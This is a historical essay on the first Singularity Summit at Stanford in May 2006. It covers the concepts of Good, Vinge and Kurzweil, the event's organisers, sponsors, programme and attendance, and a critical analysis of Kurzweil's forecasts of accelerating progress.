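# The First Singularity Summit: Stanford University, 13 May 2006

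## What "the Singularity" meant in 2006, and who was discussing it

The Singularity Summit at Stanford was a free, one-day public meeting held on 13 May 2006 in the university's Memorial Auditorium. Eleven speakers discussed whether machines would surpass human intelligence and what would follow if they did. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, an interdisciplinary degree programme on minds, language and computers, hosted it.

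The Singularity is a hypothetical future point after which technological change, usually driven by minds more intelligent than ours, makes forecasts unreliable. Most of the speakers could have accepted that definition, but they emphasized different parts of it. The idea had reached them from three writers, I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who each had a different event in mind.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

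Good was a British statistician. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), which Vinge and others date to 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. By "ultraintelligent" he meant far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could. The new machine could then design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

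That forecast failed, but the argument does not depend on it. A bigger gap is that Good's reasoning establishes that machines would design better machines, but not how quickly. If each machine takes longer to design than the one before, or improves on it by less, machines will keep getting better without anything much like an explosion.

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, named the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he accepted Good's idea of a runaway and asked how it would affect our ability to predict the future. The best analogy he saw was the rise of humans among the animals. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this much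 faster still would be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals. Vinge called the Singularity a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had felt its effects first, because their careful extrapolations kept leading to something they could not imagine.

Vinge described four ways that superhuman intelligence might arise: researchers might create artificial intelligence, large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close connection with their computers, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his idea from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s had spoken of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in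 mind, while Vinge's Singularity required superhuman intellect.

Vinge's claim about prediction grew milder over the years. When the economist Robin Hanson ran an online discussion of the idea, Vinge (1998) reduced his view to two points in *Singularity*: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued progress, and the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Vinge (2005) also explained the mathematical metaphor mildly, as a place where some regularity breaks down and nothing need become infinite. The milder wording leaves room for planning, which his earlier claim that "our models must be discarded" mostly ruled out.

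Kurzweil, an inventor and author, was the Summit's keynote speaker and had published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He described the Singularity as a period when technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based this idea on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the rate of technological progress itself grows exponentially. In the Summit's press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a person. He also predicted that our civilisation would be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. He saw human-level machines as only a step towards the Singularity, and in a later interview, Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, he reserved the word "singularity"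 for the billionfold growth in intelligence that he expected by 2045.

### How a person could accept one and reject another

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who spoke at the Summit and was a research fellow at one of its co-sponsors, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published a classification of these ideas sixteen months later. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools, Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claims are, respectively, that change feeds on itself, that minds better than ours would make the future very strange, and that better minds could build better minds. He argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict.

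The strong forms of Vinge's and Good's views both reject forecasting 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. In Vinge's view, nobody can make that forecast, since it means guessing what a superhuman mind will do. In Good's view, the forecast would greatly underestimate progress, because once machines do the designing, progress runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

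Yudkowsky believed in the intelligence explosion and put himself in Good's school. The organisers announced that his talk would ask how to shape the explosion for the benefit of humanity. To ask that, he had to reject the strong form of Vinge's claim, that nothing can be known about the world after superintelligence. If that claim were true, no one would have reason to expect any choice made beforehand to lead to a better result.

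His distinctions are sound, but his scheme is partisan. He was classifying himself and his rivals, and he wrote it because he was annoyed at people who blended the three into what he called "Singularity paste".

### The definition in the programme

In the programme's introduction, the Summit's organisers defined the Singularity as a hypothesised "event horizon" in technological development, beyond which our models of the future stop giving reliable answers. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*, a blog post written by an audience member two months after the event, reproduces the introduction. The magazine Reason (2007) later reported that Yudkowsky credited Vinge with the image.

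The definition printed in the programme was Vinge's, and it was a poor fit for the forecasts of the keynote speaker, Kurzweil. He said in the press release that his predictions came from models he had used successfully for more than 25 years. If the programme was right, those models should fail at about the point where he was using them to promise a billionfold gain. He could reasonably reply that the growth of computing power stays predictable even when its effects on people's lives do not, but that would give up a good part of the definition.

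Publicity and coverage of the event defined the Singularity in other ways. The press release described it as the creation of superintelligence itself, "as technology accelerates". michaelroyames's (2006) public listing on an events site again described a horizon, this time following either strong artificial intelligence (a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level) or the enhancement of human intelligence. Dick Lepre, who attended and wrote about the day on Daily Kos, copied a longer version from the event's website and set Kurzweil's definition beside it, without indicating that he saw a conflict. A newspaper preview reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society combined Good's and Vinge's ideas in one sentence, in which a technological intelligence learns to improve its own programming and becomes so powerful that nobody can predict what it will do.

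The programme's introduction also defined superintelligence, as a future mind that would far outdo even the ablest people at almost everything, from original science to sound judgement and dealing with others. A computer that beats the world chess champion does not qualify, because chess is only one field. A person with a sufficiently improved brain might, since the organisers wrote only that a superintelligence would "possibly" be artificial.

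That possibility connects the Singularity to transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Several people on the programme held both views, but the Singularity is a forecast, whereas transhumanism is about what is permissible and desirable. Someone can want a longer life and a better memory while thinking superintelligence is a fantasy, or expect superintelligence and dread it. Stanford had a transhumanist student group, which two freshmen, Michael Jin and Yonah Berwaldt, had founded in 2004 as a chapter of the World Transhumanist Association.

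### Earlier meetings

Stanford had already hosted a public debate on the subject on 1 April 2000, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, ran a free afternoon symposium there called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" It was a response to two 1999 books, by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which argued that computers would overtake people within the century. In his announcement, which the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded as *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, Hofstadter insisted that the books were not the works of crackpots, but he called their scenarios surrealistic and often shocking.

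Kurzweil and Moravec were main speakers, as were Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. The panel consisted of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, the radio astronomer Frank Drake and John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming. The Symbolic Systems Program was one of seven sponsors. Kurzweil, Hofstadter and the Program all returned in 2006. So did Christine Peterson, who had circulated the announcement of the earlier event to friends of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, when she was its executive director.

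The best account of the afternoon is The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), written by a man who drove 250 miles to attend. It puts the attendance at 700 to 800, more than the room could hold. This is one spectator's estimate, though he had been seated since eleven in the morning and had time to observe the crowd.

Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the deck by inviting people already inclined to think that a machine might be conscious, because he did not want another debate on that question. The sharpest disagreement was therefore about danger. Joy, who had just published a warning about new technologies in *Wired*, feared machines that could copy and modify themselves and had no values to guide them. Kurzweil mocked him with an invented press release in which Joy gave up all software and hardware development. But shortly before the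 close, Kurzweil conceded that going full speed ahead on absolutely everything was probably naive. Hofstadter told the man from The Integrity Papers afterwards that he had heard nothing new.

The Foresight Institute's *Controversial Spiritual Robots Debate Now Online* was warmer, calling the debate the best on machine intelligence that academia had seen in years. Merkle was one of Foresight's people, so the institute had an interest in praising it.

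In the Worth interview, Kurzweil recalled a poll at a Stanford conference on his 1999 forecast, presumably this one. He said the consensus among the experts was that human-level machines were hundreds of years away, if they ever came, and that a quarter of those polled answered "never". The Integrity Papers recorded no poll. If there was one, the sceptics can hardly have been the speakers, given how Hofstadter chose them.

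The other forerunner was a series of conferences called Accelerating Change, run by John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, who also spoke at the 2006 summit. At the September 2005 conference, Vinge distinguished between a soft and a hard takeoff. In a soft takeoff, the passage through the Singularity takes years, and people may argue afterwards about when it began. In a hard takeoff, it takes perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning. Vinge saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff, which he said Kurzweil and Moravec expected. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake. Eight months later, Kurzweil took up the same question in his Stanford keynote, which the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives as "The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff?"

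### The Singularity Institute before the Summit

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described itself in the press release as a research and public interest institute. It worked on beneficial artificial intelligence, the singularity, and global catastrophic risks from anticipated technologies. Tyler Emerson was its executive director. Yudkowsky, whom Reason called a cofounder, supplied the ideas, chiefly Friendly AI, his term for a self-improving AI designed to benefit humanity.

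It was a small organization and, by Emerson's own account, short of money and researchers. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, an admiring post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, credited Emerson with turning a personal venture run on force of will into a professional advocacy group, and with winning PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel as an adviser and backer. Emerson wrote in to say that Thiel had come partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him.

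In April 2006, a reader named Kip Werking started an argument under that post about what the Institute was for. He thought its members were far too confident that the Singularity would turn out well. Michael Anissimov, a sympathiser, replied that everyone he knew there was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Werking asked why, in that case, they were working so hard to bring the Singularity about. He recognised that one reason might be to get there before careless people did, but he doubted that this settled whether hastening the Singularity was better than postponing it.

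Emerson called the charge absurd, saying the Institute meant to find out whether Friendly AI could be relied on to make an intelligence explosion acceptable, and to build it only if so. Werking replied that he could find no such condition in the passages he quoted from the Institute's website. One gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits", and another called the Singularity something people could "actually go out and do".

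Werking was plainly right about what the texts said, and Emerson largely conceded this. Emerson wrote that some of the site was four or five years out of date, and that the purpose would be clearer if readers replaced "singularity" with "Friendly AI". He was not confident that the explosion would be either favourable or unfavourable, though one tangled sentence, taken literally, suggests he leaned towards unfavourable. Werking pointed out that the quotations still contained no condition after the substitution. He also asked why, if the explosion was so dreadful, the effort should not go into delaying it, even for a day.

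Emerson never addressed that directly, though he had earlier remarked that recursive self-improvement, in which a machine repeatedly redesigns itself, was an engineering problem that somebody would probably solve some day. If so, delay only changes who solves it and when. Werking accepted the premise and concluded that his own contribution would be too small to matter, which he wrote was also why he did not vote.

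Emerson politely ended the exchange on 13 April 2006. That day, the Institute and the Symbolic Systems Program announced the Summit in a press release that gave the Institute's main goal as "to ensure the creation of beneficial AI". This goal, like the wording Werking had objected to, contained no "if".

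## Organisers, sponsors, programme and attendance

The press release of 13 April named the Symbolic Systems Program as the Summit's host and the Singularity Institute as one of six co-sponsors. Some accounts soon attributed the Summit differently. Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction novelist who spoke at the event, called it "Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Summit at Stanford" on the group blog Boing Boing (2007). In *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007), a post introducing a transcript, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies wrote that the Singularity Institute had hosted the Summit.

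There are four separate roles to distinguish. The host provided the hall and lent its reputation, the co-sponsors supported the event, the organisers did the work, and the founders are the people later credited with starting an annual series.

### Stanford as host

The Symbolic Systems Program was small. In 2005–06 it had 111 active students and produced 35 graduates (Pea, Reeves and Devlin, 2006, *Annual Report for H-STAR for FY 2005–2006*). The Program was the teaching arm of CSLI, a centre that studied language, reasoning and computation. CSLI was part of H-STAR, a new Stanford institute for research on people and technology.

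The Program and CSLI hosted the summit together. Two days before the event, Doctorow quoted their statement in Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit at Stanford this Saturday* (2006). Both hosts said they were "pleased to host" the summit and described its purpose as furthering the understanding of a controversial idea.

Todd Davies, the Program's associate director, said in the press release that some people regarded the Singularity as good and worked to hasten it, while others thought it unlikely, or even dangerous and undesirable. He said Stanford wanted a range of thinkers about AI, nanotechnology and cognitive science to discuss these questions in public.

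Davies avoided endorsing the idea and mentioned its opponents as prominently as its supporters. The Singularity Institute, his partner in the announcement, was less neutral. According to the website that Kip Werking quoted that month, the Institute was among those working to hasten the Singularity.

Stanford's most practical contribution was the hall. According to Stanford University's *Memorial Auditorium*, only the university's schools, departments and student groups may currently use the building. If the same rule applied in 2006, neither the Institute nor Kurzweil could have booked it without a partner on campus. The Program also gave the Summit a Stanford name and web address, which must have been useful to a small nonprofit with an odd-sounding subject.

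It is harder to judge how much the summit mattered to the Program. Pea and colleagues left it out of their account of the Program's year, although they mentioned the fifteen summer interns. Perhaps the university did not expect the institute to report public meetings.

### The co-sponsors and the money

Leaders of three of the six co-sponsors appeared on stage. Peter Thiel, president of the San Francisco hedge fund Clarium Capital Management, moderated the Summit with Tyler Emerson of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky, also of the Institute, was a speaker. Kurzweil had founded KurzweilAI.net, a website that offered more than 600 articles on artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and related subjects, sent out a daily newsletter, and managed the sites for his two latest books.

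The other three are less obviously connected to the programme. The Stanford Transhumanist Association was the campus student group. MINE was a design studio that worked for companies and nonprofit organisations. United Therapeutics was a biotechnology company developing treatments for cardiovascular disease, cancer and infections. In the press release that Yudkowsky posted, both companies described their business at some length but did not explain why the Singularity interested them.

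In a note to the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, Emerson named only the Institute, KurzweilAI.net and the student association. Either the three companies joined late or he left them out for brevity.

Entry was free. In an online discussion of the 2008 Summit, someone who seemed to know the accounts wrote that the Stanford event had cost $110,000 and that the Institute and the sponsors had provided all of it, but did not say how they had divided the bill. A sponsor such as a design studio might have contributed work instead of cash. The figure is plausible, but it comes from a passing remark made two years after the event.

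### Who did the work

Fight Aging! had described the Singularity Institute as "the principal driving force behind the event". In his note correcting this, Emerson allowed that the description was partly accurate but insisted that the summit was "a Stanford event organized by the Symbolic Systems Program".

That overstated Stanford's role. The press release listed Emerson first among its three media contacts and gave his telephone number for further information. When reservations opened, Christine Peterson, one of the speakers, wrote a notice offering "advance kudos" to Emerson, who was putting the meeting together. The reception after the Summit, at the Computer History Museum, was for speakers, press and "friends of the Institute", which suggests that the Program was not in charge.

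The blog post "Singularity Summit Opens", quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, gave Emerson the fullest credit. It praised him for having "led this effort in conjunction with Kurzweil" and for carrying it out without a glitch.

The part about Kurzweil needs some caution. An audience member who wrote about the day for Science and Reason said that Kurzweil's publicist wrote that post. She was presumably Renee Blodgett, whom the press release listed as the contact for bloggers and the business press. A publicist has an obvious reason to associate her client with a success. Peterson thanked only Emerson, and Emerson, in his correction, mentioned Kurzweil's website only as a co-sponsor.

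It is fairly safe to call Emerson the organiser. Davies helped him from the Stanford side. It is uncertain how much of the planning Kurzweil did, but he was clearly important to the event. He was the keynote speaker, his website was a co-sponsor, and his recent book had made the subject familiar to many people who would not otherwise have heard of it.

### Three lists of founders

The April 2006 press release announced a single day rather than a series, so there was little reason at the time to discuss founders. Later lists of founders disagree. When the Institute announced the 2008 Summit, it named Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel. The same organisation, under its new name, MIRI, credits itself, Kurzweil and Thiel on its page *Singularity Summit*. Wikipedia credits Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel.

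Kurzweil and Thiel are on all three lists, which differ on who joins them. If the remaining place should go to a person, Emerson has by far the best claim. The Institute named him when the event was only two years old, and the people who gave out credit in 2006 had also named him. MIRI instead lists the organisation he had directed, which does not really contradict this, although its page mentions Emerson only in the lists of recordings, as one of the people who introduced the 2006 and 2007 Summits.

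Wikipedia's version is the hardest to defend, because neither Peterson nor the publicist credited Yudkowsky with arranging anything. Yudkowsky did give a talk, publicise the event on a mailing list, and supply most of the ideas the Institute stood for. He is probably on the list because he is the best-known person the Institute ever employed.

He did influence the Summit indirectly, because his work had helped draw Thiel to the Institute. Emerson reported this to explain Thiel's support for the Institute, not his part in the Summit, but the two were very likely connected, since Thiel's fund co-sponsored the event and Thiel moderated it with the Institute's director.

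Thiel funded the event through Clarium and lent it his name, which was influential in Silicon Valley, but no source from 2006 credits him with planning it. Whether he counts as a founder depends on how the term is defined. The Symbolic Systems Program is on none of the lists, even though Emerson had once insisted that the event was entirely Stanford's.

### The programme

Emerson's notice in Boing Boing's *Singularity conference at Stanford on May 13* (2006) gave the hours as 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Davies, Emerson and Thiel opened the day, and eleven speakers gave talks.

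The table below follows the order in the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. This is probably the speaking order, since a recollection in Science and Reason also puts Hofstadter second. The last column paraphrases the questions the organisers announced in April.

| Speaker | Title of talk | Question announced in April |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and author | The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff? | Will the takeoff be gradual or rapid, and how will people stay in control? |
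| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario | How likely is a network of superminds to eclipse or absorb us within a few decades? |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher at Oxford | Artificial Intelligence and existential risks | Will superintelligence help us to reduce existential risks? |
| Sebastian Thrun, director of Stanford's AI laboratory | Toward human-level intelligence in autonomous cars | How does AI compare with human skills, given the recent race between robot cars? |
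| Cory Doctorow, science-fiction novelist | Singularity or Dark Age? | Will our technology serve us or control us? |
| K. Eric Drexler, nanotechnology pioneer | Productive Nanosystems: Toward a Super-Exponential Threshold in Physical Technology | Will productive nanosystems lead to still more complex ones, in a loop that speeds up change? |
| Max More, futurist | Cognitive and Emotional Singularities: Will Superintelligence come with Superwisdom? | Will our emotional and ethical intelligence keep up with our cognitive powers? |
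| Christine Peterson, nanotechnology pioneer | Bringing Humanity and the Biosphere through the Singularity | How can we bring people and the biosphere through safely? |
| John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation | Searching for the Big Picture: Systems Theories of Accelerating Change | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, research fellow of the Singularity Institute | The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion | How can we shape the intelligence explosion so that it benefits humanity? |
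| Bill McKibben, author | Being good enough | None |

The existential risks in Bostrom's title are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Drexler's productive nanosystems are molecular-scale machines that build products, including more machines, with atomic precision.

The announced questions did not always match the prepared talks. On Boing Boing, Doctorow gave his talk the subtitle "How the copyright wars threaten technological progress", which is much narrower than the announced question of whether technology will serve or control us. Bostrom's question was only about whether superintelligence could help with other dangers, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism, and not about whether superintelligence might itself be dangerous.

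The organisers announced that McKibben would take part remotely from Maine using Teleportec, a two-way system that shows a speaker life-size and in three dimensions.

Kurzweil is listed again after McKibben's talk, for a "follow up". He was the only speaker with two turns, the first and the last. MIRI's list of recordings also includes two panel discussions with questions, but not the panellists' names.

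Two men who have been linked to the programme are missing from both lists. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, was listed as a speaker in the press release, and Doctorow still included him two days before the event. He seems not to have given a talk and may never have planned one, since Peterson had written that Jurvetson and Thiel would moderate a panel on a subject still to be announced.

*Short Attention Span Theater* (2006), posted the day after the Summit on what appears to be Jurvetson's own blog, gives a spectator's view. The author photographed Doctorow on stage while Doctorow photographed the audience, described Hofstadter's cartoons and Thrun's videos, and did not mention having a role himself. He complained that he had just finished four conferences in five days. He might still have chaired one of the recorded panels.

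The other man is Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who works on defeating ageing. The IEET post presents its transcript as a talk he gave at the 2006 Summit. But the press release did not announce him, and the transcript reads more like a promotional interview than a conference talk. De Grey begins by stating his name, then explains why he advises the Singularity Institute and why its work deserves support.

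An audience member complained in Science and Reason that he would have liked someone to talk rigorously about the near-term prospects for life extension, and that even Kurzweil had not gone into it. He would probably not have written this if he had heard de Grey, whose whole subject was life extension. The Institute may well have filmed de Grey that year, or even that weekend, and someone later mislabelled the recording. He did speak at the 2009 Summit.

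### How many people came

The summit was open to anyone who reserved a seat. The listing that michaelroyames posted on an events site on 10 April gave the number of seats as around 1,800. Three days later, Yudkowsky urged members of his mailing list to hurry. By 11 May, according to Boing Boing, the event was full and had a waiting list. According to a comment under the events listing, the organisers offered seats to the first 200 people on the waiting list who replied.

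Kurzweil's publicist reported "1,800+ seats filled, and another 1,000 on the wait list". About two weeks after the event, a columnist for the magazine *Business 2.0* wrote in CNN Money's *Readying a radical business plan* that the largest auditorium on the Stanford campus was "packed to capacity".

The publicist's figure of more than 1,800 people is higher than Memorial Auditorium could have seated, unless the hall has lost seats since 2006. Stanford University gives the capacity as 1,714, and another of its guides to the campus theatres gives 1,711. Most likely, somebody rounded the capacity up for the announcements, and the publicist then treated the rounded number as a head count.

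The hall was not full. Brad Templeton, who was there, put the waiting list at around 700 in a blog post the following week, *More conference notes* (2006), and recalled a few hundred empty seats in the balcony. Emerson, an organiser, replied on 27 May that he would rather turn a few people away through overbooking "than see a few hundred seats empty, as happened at the Singularity Summit". Emerson's reply is better evidence than either of the reports of a full house, because an organiser has no motive to make his own event sound emptier than it was.

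If "a few hundred" empty seats means 200 to 400, then roughly 1,300 to 1,500 people were in the hall when Templeton looked up. The hall has 904 seats on the lower level and 810 in the balcony. An audience of 1,400 could have filled the lower level and left more than a third of the balcony empty, so the columnist could have sat downstairs and believed the hall was packed.

Even the lower figure is close to twice the 700 to 800 people a spectator counted at Hofstadter's debate on the same campus six years earlier. At that attendance and a total cost of $110,000, the organisers would have spent about $80 per person.

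The two figures for the waiting list may be roughly consistent. If the list once held 1,000 names and the organisers then offered seats to 200 of them, about 800 would have remained, close to Templeton's 700. This is a guess, but if the announced 1,800 was the number of reservations, at least 2,500 people tried to get a seat on either figure. Only a little over half that many attended, and some people on the waiting list stayed at home although there were empty seats.

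Templeton blamed the no-shows on free admission. When an event is free, people register just in case, and as many as half of them never appear. The Summit did well by that standard, since only about one in five seem to have stayed away. He suggested charging a small fee, which can raise attendance because people who have paid feel they ought to come. The Long Now Foundation, which ran free talks in San Francisco, charged five dollars to hold a seat whenever it expected a crowd.

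He also proposed making everyone confirm by web or telephone the day before, so that people on the waiting list could take the places of those who did not. Emerson thanked him for the idea but wanted data first. He thought that with reliable no-show rates from similar events, both free and cheap, an organiser could overbook to within about five per cent.

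## Accelerating progress: Kurzweil's case and Hofstadter's objections

Kurzweil gave the Summit's first talk and Hofstadter the second. In 2000 Hofstadter had chaired the debate. This time he spoke as a critic.

Kurzweil had been making his case in lectures and articles since his book came out. The sentences that reporters wrote down at Stanford are very close to sentences in *Reinventing humanity* (2006), his article in The Futurist that spring. His other talks and writings from the period are therefore a good guide to the reasoning behind the keynote.

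### From faster computers to human-level machines

Kurzweil's argument starts from Moore's law, which he saw as the latest part of a much older trend. *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2006), a lecture first given in July 2005, plotted 49 famous computers, beginning with the punch-card machines that processed the 1890 American census. Computing had grown exponentially for a century, through punch cards, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever engineers reached the limits of one technology, pressure to keep going led them to another. Intel expected transistors to be only a few atoms wide by 2022, and Kurzweil thought three-dimensional circuits built from molecules would then take over.

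How fast computing improves depends on what one counts. A dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and ten million in 2002, so the price halved about every eighteen months. Kurzweil shortened this period to 1.1 years by including the extra speed of smaller transistors, and to about a year by including other improvements. He also believed that the doubling time was shrinking, and some of his claims depended on this. He told ACM Ubiquity (2006) that the power of information technology was doubling every year and would grow by a factor of a billion in 25 years. Doubling every year would give a factor of only about 34 million in that time, and reaching a billion would take about thirty doublings, or one every ten months.

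He then extended the pattern to everything that handles information, in which he included DNA sequencing, data storage, Internet traffic and the resolution of brain scans. He expected medicine to follow before long. Magnetic storage also improved exponentially, although the engineers who shrink magnetic spots on a disk work on a different problem from those who shrink transistors, usually for different companies. Biologists took 15 years to sequence HIV and 31 days to sequence SARS.

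Kurzweil explained the smoothness of the curves by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the gas as a whole follows exact laws, and he thought that thousands of unpredictable projects add up to a predictable trend in the same way. The analogy is weak because molecules are vastly more numerous than research projects, move almost independently, and are not affected by forecasts. Chip companies knew about Moore's law, and planned and spent to keep up with it. Some of the smoothness may come from that spending, in which case the trend could end if the spending stopped.

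Kurzweil attributed the separate curves to the law of accelerating returns. He argued that evolution, and technology after it, builds each stage with the products of the last, so each stage arrives sooner. He estimated that the first cells took billions of years, the main animal body plans ten million, *Homo sapiens* a few hundred thousand, and early technology such as fire and the wheel tens of thousands. Critics complained that he had plotted only the events that fell on his line. He answered with fourteen lists of milestones from other sources, including Carl Sagan and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and the points scattered somewhat but followed the same slope. He therefore did not pick these points himself, but the list-makers may all share a bias, since people know recent history in more detail and so find more milestones in it.

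To get from computing to intelligence, Kurzweil needed an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Ten days before the Summit, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he estimated 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second, based on working simulations of brain regions, and used the top of the range to be safe. *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006) cites other estimates, including Hans Moravec's, that were a hundred to a thousand times lower. Moravec assumed that purpose-built algorithms could do the brain's work without imitating it closely. If computing doubles every year, an error of a factor of 1,000 moves the predicted date by only ten years.

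Kurzweil's argument relied on brain scanning because a computer as fast as a brain could still lack intelligence. He said that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and he expected researchers to work out the principles of several hundred brain regions within about twenty years. They could then run the same principles on far more powerful hardware. According to Chao and Aggarwal's (2006) notes in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he gave an early example in a talk to artificial intelligence researchers two months after the Summit, a simulation of the cerebellum with over 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses.

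Kurzweil also argued that the job was manageable. The genome contains the design of the brain and compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, so he concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished organ. But the length of a set of instructions is a poor guide to how hard they are to understand. A programmer can write a page of code whose behaviour nobody can predict without running it, and a genome takes effect only inside a living cell, in a developing body, with years of upbringing to follow. Kurzweil described his analysis as a kind of existence proof that the software would come, but it would prove that only if brain scans led to understanding on schedule, which was doubtful.

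From these premises, Kurzweil predicted adequate hardware by 2020, a working knowledge of the brain by the mid-2020s, and a machine that passes the Turing test by 2029. Many people who accepted the trends still thought 2029 was absurdly early. He usually answered them with a story about a Nobel-winning biologist, who had told him that self-replicating technology was a century away because the field had solved about 1 per cent of the problem in the past year. Kurzweil accepted that figure but argued that if the yearly amount doubles, the next six years add 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 per cent, and the field finishes in seven years instead of a hundred.

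Kurzweil used the Human Genome Project in the same way, since it was only about 1 per cent complete when half its time had passed. This reasoning works for a genome project because everyone knew what a finished genome would look like and how much was left, but nobody in 2006 could have said what 1 per cent of human-level intelligence was.

### "20,000 years of progress"

Kurzweil told the Stanford audience, as CNN Money reported, that the 21st century would bring "more like 20,000 years of progress at today's rate" than 100. The figure follows from his belief that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Set the rate in the year 2000 at 1. It reaches 2 at the end of the first decade, 4 at the end of the second and 1,024 at the end of the tenth. If each decade counts at the rate it finally reaches, the century contains

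10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460

years of progress at the rate of 2000. The same rule run backwards gives 10 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/512), almost exactly 20 years, for the whole of the twentieth century, and this is the figure in Kurzweil's article.

The rule overstates progress because it applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate climbs smoothly, the two totals fall to about 14,800 and 14.4 years. Their ratio is 1,024 in both cases, so Kurzweil's claim that this century would see roughly a thousand times as much progress as the last was better supported.

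He added that the next "20 years" of progress would take 14 years and the 20 after that only seven. In *Appendix L*, a critic's supplement to his own book, Bess continues this sequence and finds that it soon becomes absurd. If every interval were half as long as the one before, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's two rounded numbers make this misreading easy, but a rate that doubles every decade produces intervals of roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The intervals keep shrinking, but more and more slowly, so their total has no upper limit.

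The harder problem is what "rate of progress" measures. The sum makes sense only if a unit of progress is the same size in 1900 as in 2090. Kurzweil meant what he called the paradigm-shift rate, the speed at which people introduce and adopt new ways of doing things. He cannot have meant computing power, which by his account doubles every year and would grow by a factor of 2^100 in a century.

One of Kurzweil's own measures gives a much slower acceleration. He said that the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the American population, while the Web took seven years. Adoption therefore became seven times as fast over the 115 years or so between the two inventions. A rate that doubled every decade would have risen nearly three thousandfold. The adoption figures give a doubling time of about forty years, and a century at that pace would contain some 270 years of progress instead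 of 20,000. Kurzweil could reply that many more inventions now spread at once, but he would then need to count them and weight them by importance, and there is no agreed way to do the weighting.

Kurzweil's two rates also imply that large gains in computing bring only small gains in progress. If computing doubles every year and the pace of progress doubles every decade, computing must grow a thousandfold to double the pace of progress. In his September 2005 talk, Vinge suggested an even less favourable possibility, that the Singularity might fail to happen because the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponential growth in hardware would then bring only linear improvement.

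### A soft takeoff, and who stays in control

Kurzweil expected what Vinge called a soft takeoff, lasting years, rather than a hard one, lasting days. Chao and Aggarwal noted his conclusion in July as "Exponential growth is soft but ultimately profoundly transformative". He expected human-level machines in 2029 and the Singularity in the 2040s, which also suggests a soft takeoff. He usually dated the Singularity to 2045, though he gave 2042 in the July 2005 lecture. He estimated the combined capacity of all human brains at 10^26 calculations per second, ten billion times that of one brain. The first machine to equal one person would therefore add almost nothing to the total, and machines would need years to overtake the whole species.

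Kurzweil's case is weakest on Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines do the designing. Kurzweil did expect something similar, and wrote that the process of creating intelligence would go into "hyper drive" once people had understood the brain's methods and extended them. He seems to have assumed that his curves already allowed for this, but it is hard to see how they could, because he drew them from a century in which people did all the designing.

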